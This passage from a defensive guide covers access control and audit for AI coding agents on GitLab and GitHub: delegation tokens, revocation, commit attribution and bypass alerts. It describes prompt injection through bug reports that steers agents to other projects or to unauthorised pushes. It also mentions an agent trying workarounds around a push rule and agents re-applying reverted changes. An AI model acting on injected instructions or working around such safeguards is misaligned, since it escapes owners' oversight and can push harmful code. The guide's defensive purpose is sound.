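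A flow can also reach projects other than the one where it started. According to GitLab, it can access every project that the person can access and to which the service account has been added. If the shop and the payroll system use the same flow, and Alice works on both, a flow she starts in the shop's project can also open the payroll project, even if she has never used the flow there. An instruction hidden in a bug report about the shop could then send the agent to the payroll code.

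When someone who can open every project in a group, such as the group's owner, starts the flow, only the service account's memberships limit which projects the flow can reach, so it is safer for an ordinary developer to start it when the task doesn't need an owner. A company can also turn the flow off in sensitive projects or create a separate custom flow for them, since each custom flow gets its own service account.

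GitLab considered giving each agent one account across a GitLab server. This would have let people call on `@claude` from any project, but a flaw in composite identity might have exposed every user of GitLab.com. GitLab chose separate accounts for each group, which have clumsier names but limit the damage from such a flaw to one group. This seems the right choice for accounts that can change code.

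### Agents that delegate to other agents

An agent may pass part of Alice's task to another agent. If a planning agent asks a coding agent to write the fix, token exchange can record both:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "coding-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "planning-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The coding agent is the current actor, and the planning agent is an earlier one. Jones and colleagues require servers to ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. If the planning agent is only allowed to read code but the coding agent is allowed to push, the platform can accept a push that the planning agent requested. A bug report that misleads the planning agent could then lead to a change that the planning agent has no permission to make.

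South recommends narrowing the permissions at each handover, a practice called scope attenuation. The authorisation server can do this by refusing to give the coding agent a broader scope than the planning agent had. South also describes two token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits, that let an agent create a more restricted copy of its token without contacting the issuer. Going through the server each time is slower, but it gives the organisation one place to set policy and withdraw access.

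Under strict narrowing, however, a planning agent that can only read code could never hand a task that ends in a push to another agent, so the team would have to give it write access just so it could pass that access on. It may be better for an ordinary program to start both agents separately, each with a token that fits its part of Alice's request.

Otsuka and colleagues found that OAuth handles a single handover well, but that no production-ready standard lets every server trace a longer chain back to the person. Servers also have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. One service may call a permission "push code" and another "write contents", and neither can automatically determine whether the second is broader. This matters less when the chain stays within one hosting platform.

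Three more drafts try to make the history of a chain harder to fake:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define six ways to record a chain, which differ in how much of it they disclose. The latest version is valid until 17 December 2026.
- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, add a verifiable list of handovers to the token. Their March version had a stated expiry date of 18 September 2026, although their July framework still relies on the proposal.
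- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor-Signed Hop Proofs*, has each agent sign its own step and the destination it authorised. This version is valid until 5 January 2027.

Signatures like these could stop a compromised agent from inventing earlier steps. They can't show whether an agent understood its task or whether a stranger's text misled it.

In the ADK case, the second workflow could have rejected adk-bot's comment if the comment had also carried the identity of the outsider behind it. A proposed GitLab code change, *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, includes a test of a related safeguard, in which GitLab refuses to start an ordinary flow because the requester is itself a service account.

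For most coding work, a team can avoid long chains of credentials by having every agent hand its patch to a separate write job.

### Withdrawing access

Suppose an agent exchanges Alice's token for its own one-hour token at 9:50, and at 10:00 Alice moves to another team and loses access to the shop's code. Jones and colleagues explain that the exchange doesn't tightly link the two tokens, so cancelling Alice's doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's. A platform that trusts what is written in the token could accept the agent's pushes until 10:50.

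A platform that looks up current permissions can refuse much sooner. GitLab checks the permissions of both Alice and her agent on every API request, so removing Alice from the project should stop the agent at its next request, even if the token hasn't expired. The team should still revoke the token, because it may work in other projects that Alice and the agent share. A program can also renew GitLab's composite tokens like ordinary OAuth tokens, so the team has to stop the renewals too.

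South calls revocation in chains of agents a largely unsolved problem. If each agent can make restricted copies of its token without contacting the issuer, the issuer may have no record of which copies exist. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard that lets services send each other notices when someone withdraws access. The framework helps only if every service in the chain is set up to receive the notices.

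South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows. An agent fixing one bug might get a token that works for five pushes, so a thief or a malfunctioning agent couldn't keep pushing for the full hour. Any of the five pushes could still do harm, and the hosting platform or a broker would have to count them. A broker that makes the pushes itself could add this limit fairly easily.

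Revoking a token leaves the agent's account in place. South recommends that a team retiring an agent delete its identity and remove it from every access list. On a hosting platform, that includes removing it from bypass and push lists and deleting any stored keys that could create new tokens.

### Runs with several people behind them, or none

An on-behalf-of token normally names one person, but an agent in a team's chat channel may take instructions from several. South notes that no popular protocol supports this. If Bob, a Reporter, describes a change and Alice, a Maintainer, replies "go ahead", a token that names Alice lets the agent make Bob's change with her access. Limiting the agent to permissions that everyone in the channel has would be safer, but the presence of one Reporter would then prevent it from pushing anything. A practical compromise is to have one person explicitly start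 each task and see what the agent is about to do.

The people who read the agent's answer may also have less access than the person who asked. South gives the example of a finance chief's agent that reveals salaries in a shared channel. A coding agent could similarly expose a confidential security report by quoting it in a merge request that the whole company can read. The intersection rule doesn't prevent these leaks because it only limits what the agent can open.

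Some runs, such as a job that updates libraries at 2 a.m., are not done on behalf of a particular person. In January 2025, GitLab was considering linking such runs to another kind of identity. According to its newest documentation, scheduled flows instead run without composite identity. GitLab warns that the service account's role is then the only limit on what the flow can do. Anyone who can change the flow's instructions or schedule may therefore be able to use that account's permissions, as with any other service account.

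GitLab's proposed code change, which it described as an experimental first version, adds some safeguards. The token contains no user ID, has a single scope and expires after an hour. Before each run, GitLab checks that the account is active, belongs to a group or project and is a member of the project where it will work. That version reused the account that also serves flows started by people, but the newest documentation describes a dedicated account. A dedicated account is better because a team can restrict it without affecting the flows people start.

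According to GitLab's *Adds flow schedule execution*, GitLab skips a failed scheduled run without retrying it and turns the schedule off after three failures in a row. This should stop an agent that fails every night because the server refuses its push, but it won't stop one that completes its run by making a harmful change.

Naming the schedule's creator in the token would restore the intersection, but the creator didn't ask for each run, and the job would stop working when that person left. South argues that long-running agents need a lasting identity separate from the person who started them, and warns that such an identity is a valuable target for thieves. A team can reduce the risk by recording a person responsible for the account and reviewing its role whenever someone else takes over.

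An agent may still need someone's permission at night. South recommends the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication standard, which sends the request to a person's phone or another device so that they can answer later. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can handle large numbers of autonomous agents, and South also expects that people who receive too many requests will approve them without reading them. For a change to main, a merge request already lets someone review the code and answer the next morning. The library updater therefore needs only the Developer role in one project, provided that nobody can push directly to main and only Maintainers can merge.

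## Recording who pushed and checking that the rules hold

If main requires review, an unreviewed commit there means a rule failed or someone had an exemption. To find out which, the team has to know whose credential was used to push the commit. The author and committer names on the commit are poor evidence, because Git takes them from the program that made it. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that anyone with write access can set the author and committer to any name and email address.

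Attackers sometimes disguise their commits as the work of bots. Silicon's *Spoofing sur GitHub* reports that in 2023, thieves used stolen personal access tokens to push hundreds of commits that looked like Dependabot's. In May 2026, the Megalodon campaign hit more than 5,500 repositories with malicious commits from a supposed "build-bot". Reports differ on how the commits got in. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* describes maintainers accepting them, while IlSoftware.it's *L'attacco Megalodon ha compromesso oltre 5.500 repository GitHub* describes attackers with write access changing workflow files directly. A record of the account behind each push could resolve this, since the name "build-bot" doesn't show who pushed the commits.

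### Five identities behind one commit

Suppose Alice asks an agent to fix the double postage charge, and the agent pushes through an ordinary user account called `shop-agent`. Its software follows GitLab's convention of naming the agent as the commit's author and the person as its committer.

| Identity | What it means | Where the record comes from | In this commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Who wrote the change | The program that made the commit | The agent |
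| Committer | Who added the change to the project | The program that made the commit | Alice |
| Signer | Whose key signed the commit | A signature the platform can check | Nobody, because the agent has no signing key |
| Pusher | Whose credential delivered the commit | The platform's own authentication | `shop-agent` |
| Requester | Who asked for the change | The product that received the request | Alice |

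Some projects require a commit's author and committer to differ. The compiler project LLVM requires this whenever someone adds another person's work, according to its forum thread *Attributing a commit to a different author*.

A signature is stronger evidence than either name. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) explains that a signature ties a commit to a key registered in the user's GitHub account. It can't show who used the key, and a thief who has the key can sign malicious commits. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* (2024) says that a commit stays verified once GitHub has checked its signature at the first push. The badge on an old commit therefore shows that the signature was valid at that time, even if the team has since learned that someone had stolen the key.

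*Git and Non Repudiation, Revisited* contrasts Git with older, centralised systems, which checked a person's authorisation at every commit. A Git commit happens on the developer's machine, so the server can authenticate only the push. The pusher is usually the best place to start an investigation.

A team can also have the platform fill in a commit's author and committer. One GitHub API operation creates a commit, records the credential's owner as its author and normally signs it. The program can't choose either name. This would suit a write job that receives patches from an agent, but another GitHub API does let a program choose the names.

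Git has no field for the person who requested a change. If the agent's software doesn't record who asked for it, the team may have to search old chat messages to find out.

### GitHub's record of the pusher

GitHub has long authenticated pushes, but on 12 October 2026 it announced that it would permanently attach the pusher's identity to each commit. The website and API now show that identity beside the author and committer. The feature is in limited public preview, and GitHub Enterprise customers have to ask their account team for access.

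The preview includes a rule called "Committer must match pusher", which blocks a push if a commit's committer address isn't one of the pusher's verified email addresses. With this rule, an attacker who takes over a junior developer's account couldn't push commits that name a trusted maintainer as committer, but could still name the maintainer as author because the rule doesn't check the author field.

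The postage fix would probably fail this rule, since its committer is Alice and its pusher is `shop-agent`. A forged commit has the same kind of mismatch, so the server can't distinguish the two without a record that Alice delegated the work.

GitLab has already dealt with this problem. Its older rule, "Reject unverified users", also requires the committer's address to belong to the pusher. *Add composite identity checks for commit* describes GitLab's own agent struggling to push under this rule and trying workarounds. The code change makes GitLab check the commit against the person linked to the service account, which is possible because GitLab's composite token identifies that person. GitHub's announcement doesn't mention a similar exception.

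Other automation has run into GitLab's rule too:

- In *Push Commits with Project Access Token*, a forum thread, GitLab refused a bot's library updates. The user tried an address based on the bot's generated username, and GitLab refused that as well.
- *Using access tokens with push rule restrictions* describes a release pipeline that could no longer push its new version number.
- Google's Dataform, a tool for managing data pipelines, used its own no-reply address as committer. According to *GitLab and Dataform integration*, customers had to switch the rule off, which removed the check for everyone.
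- GitLab's *Prepare push rules for committer email change* adapted the rules so that they wouldn't block commits that GitLab itself signs on its website.

GitHub hasn't explained how its rule treats apps, merges made on the website or a push that includes a colleague's commits. Apps may be a particular problem because the data GitHub sends to other programs about a bot's push can leave the pusher's email address blank, so the rule may have no address to compare.

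A team in the preview should try each of these cases before turning the rule on for everyone. If the agent has a user account, the simplest solution is to make the agent both author and committer and name Alice in the pull request. This shouldn't weaken GitHub's approval rules, which depend on who opened the pull request and who pushed last. On GitLab, the committer can affect who may approve, so Alice should remain the committer. If an app can't satisfy the rule, the team can exempt it through a separate ruleset.

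### What Copilot's commits record

GitHub controls the whole process for Copilot cloud agent, so it can connect a commit to the task behind it. The commit is signed and lists Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as the co-author. Since March 2026, the commit message has also included a permanent link to the session logs (GitHub, *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, 2026).

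Anyone can type a co-author line into a commit message, so the line proves nothing by itself. On a genuine Copilot commit, the signature covers the message, which makes the line as reliable as GitHub's own record of who started the task. Teams that squash a pull request's commits when merging should check that the squashed commit keeps the link to the logs.

The logs of Copilot's cloud sessions show its reasoning and the tools it used. The tool calls are firmer evidence because a model's account of its reasons can be incomplete or wrong. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, people can archive these sessions but can't delete them, and anyone with access to the repository can read them.

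Enterprise owners can also filter the audit log for Copilot's actions over the last 180 days. GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists a field for the person who initiated the event and another for the agent's session. An investigator can use these fields to find everything a session did, including actions that left no commit.

GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feature that lets some enterprises also send prompts, responses and tool calls to their own log store. GitHub trims a record's content to fit a 1 MB limit, so a very long prompt may be incomplete. The store will also contain any confidential code or text people gave the agent, so the team should restrict who can read it.

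### What GitLab's audit events record

Since version 19.3, GitLab's audit events have named both the service account and the human it acts for when an agent uses a composite identity. If a service account called Bug Fixer acts for Alice, the event lists the author as "Bug Fixer on behalf of @alice". Alice's details also appear separately in `human_author_id`, `human_author_name` and `human_author_username`. GitLab cuts the combined name off at 255 characters, so searches should use `human_author_id`.

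The extra fields appear only when the service account made the request. If Alice herself assigns the agent as a reviewer, the event lists only her. An investigator can therefore separate what Alice did from what an agent did for her.

Other GitLab pages may not match the audit event. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform*, an issue about commit attribution, reports that a merge request's activity feed named the person as the author of an agent's commit, because GitLab had used that person's identity to authorise the Git operation. Someone investigating a push should compare the commit, the audit event and the session.

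The records also have gaps. GitLab treats membership, sessions and data access as separate evidence:

- The project's member list shows that the service account could open the project, but not that it did.
- A session shows that a flow ran and for whom. GitLab deletes sessions after a retention period.
- One type of audit event records requests to GitLab's REST API, but not Git operations such as copying the repository. The job logs show the commands a flow ran.

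AI audit events can add detail, but only if someone turned on their storage before the session ran. A team should check this setting before an incident occurs.

### Listing who can change main

Records are more useful if the team knows which pushes to expect. The team should therefore list every identity that can write to the repository, merge into main, bypass a rule or edit the rules, and redo the list every few months and whenever it adds an agent.

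The list has to include roles, teams, apps, deploy keys and stored tokens as well as the names on the members page, because all of these can give access. Bypass lists can also name individual accounts. According to GitHub, someone whose custom role includes the "edit repository rules" permission can change rulesets without being an administrator. An auditor without admin access may need an administrator's help to see who is exempt.

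Each entry needs an owner and a reason. The shop's list might include these:

| Identity | Access | Owner | Reason | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug-fixing agent's app | Writes to branches under `agent/`; exempt from the commit email rule | Alice | Proposes fixes | Keep |
| Release app | Pushes to main without review | Bob | Updates the version number | Keep, after checking that no agent can use its key |
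| Copilot | Exempt from the signing rule | Nobody | Couldn't sign commits before April 2026 | Remove the exemption |
| Administrator's token in an old workflow | Pushes to main and edits rules | Someone who has left | Unknown | Revoke |

The owner should be someone who can explain why the access is still needed. If nobody can, the team should remove the access at a quiet time and see whether anything breaks. Many stored tokens have no expiry date, so someone has to revoke them.

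An agent that uses a developer's own account is harder to audit, but giving it a separate token helps. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists fields for a token's ID and scopes. These fields can show which of the developer's tokens performed an action.

### Testing that the server refuses the agent

A server may not enforce the rules shown on its settings page. GitLab's *Group-level Push Rules Not Enforced on Projects* reports that after someone turned on "Reject unverified users" for a whole group, projects without push rules of their own still accepted unverified addresses.

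The team should test the agent's access in a disposable repository, where a push that wrongly succeeds does no harm. The repository needs the same rules and bypass lists as the real one, and the agent needs the same role and token permissions. A person can then make these attempts with the agent's credential:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Push to a branch under `agent/` | Accepted |
| Push directly to main | Refused |
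| Merge an unapproved pull request into main | Refused |
| Create a branch outside `agent/` | Refused |
| Edit or disable a ruleset | Refused |

The accepted push confirms that the token is valid. If the token had expired, every other test attempt would be rejected, and the rules would appear to work. The merge test catches an account in "pull requests only" bypass mode, which the direct push test would miss.

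Afterwards, the team should compare the rules and exemptions in the test repository with those on the real main branch. It should run the tests again whenever it changes a ruleset, a role or the agent's app, since any of these changes can allow a push that was blocked before.

### Alerting on each bypass

GitHub records how its rulesets evaluated each push, and people can filter these records to show only bypasses. GitHub also provides the records through its API, for one repository or a whole organisation, so a small program can check them every few minutes and send an alert. The alert should go to someone other than the owner of the exempt account.

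An account in "exempt" mode won't trigger this alert. The team can find that account's direct pushes by comparing new commits on main with merged pull requests. At the shop, only the release app should add a commit without a pull request, and that commit should change only the version number. A separate alert for changes to rules and bypass lists would catch someone who turns a rule off, pushes and turns it on again.

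Alerts and records come too late to stop the first harmful push. According to IlSoftware.it, Megalodon reached 5,500 repositories in about six hours, so a team that read its alerts the next morning could have learned of the attack only after it was over. If a push to main deploys automatically, even a prompt alert may arrive after customers have received the change.

Records can still deter a developer who might otherwise push without review and blame the agent. They do less to deter a thief, because the pusher field will show the victim whose token the thief used. An agent that treats a refused push as an obstacle may not consider the audit log.

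### Rehearsing the response

Manually revoking an exposed secret takes about 40 days on average, and about one in five takes more than 90 days, according to GitHub figures reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026). The figures cover many kinds of password and key, some of which are hard to replace without interrupting a service. A team should be able to revoke an agent's token much faster, provided it knows who can revoke it and what else will stop working.

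A rehearsal can start with a harmless unwanted commit in the disposable repository. The team times how long it takes to notice the commit, identify the pusher, revoke the token and confirm that the server refuses the revoked token. For a GitHub App, the team should also suspend the app or replace its private key.

The team should undo the commit only after that, because an agent that still has access and treats its task as unfinished might put the change back. Stopping a Copilot session doesn't remove the commits it has already pushed to GitHub.

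The usual way to undo a commit is to add another that reverses it. On a protected branch this normally needs a pull request and an approval, so a rehearsal of the process should include finding a reviewer outside working hours. Otherwise, someone may turn off the review rule during a real incident and forget to turn it back on. The original commit stays in the branch's history, so the team also has to replace any password or other secret it exposed.

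It may have to withdraw releases as well. TechRadar reported that Megalodon compromised the repository of Tiledesk, a chat platform, without touching the account that published its packages. The maintainer unknowingly published versions 2.18.6 to 2.18.12 from the altered code between 19 and 21 May. Repairing main would have protected the next release, but anyone who had installed one of those seven versions would still have had the malicious code.
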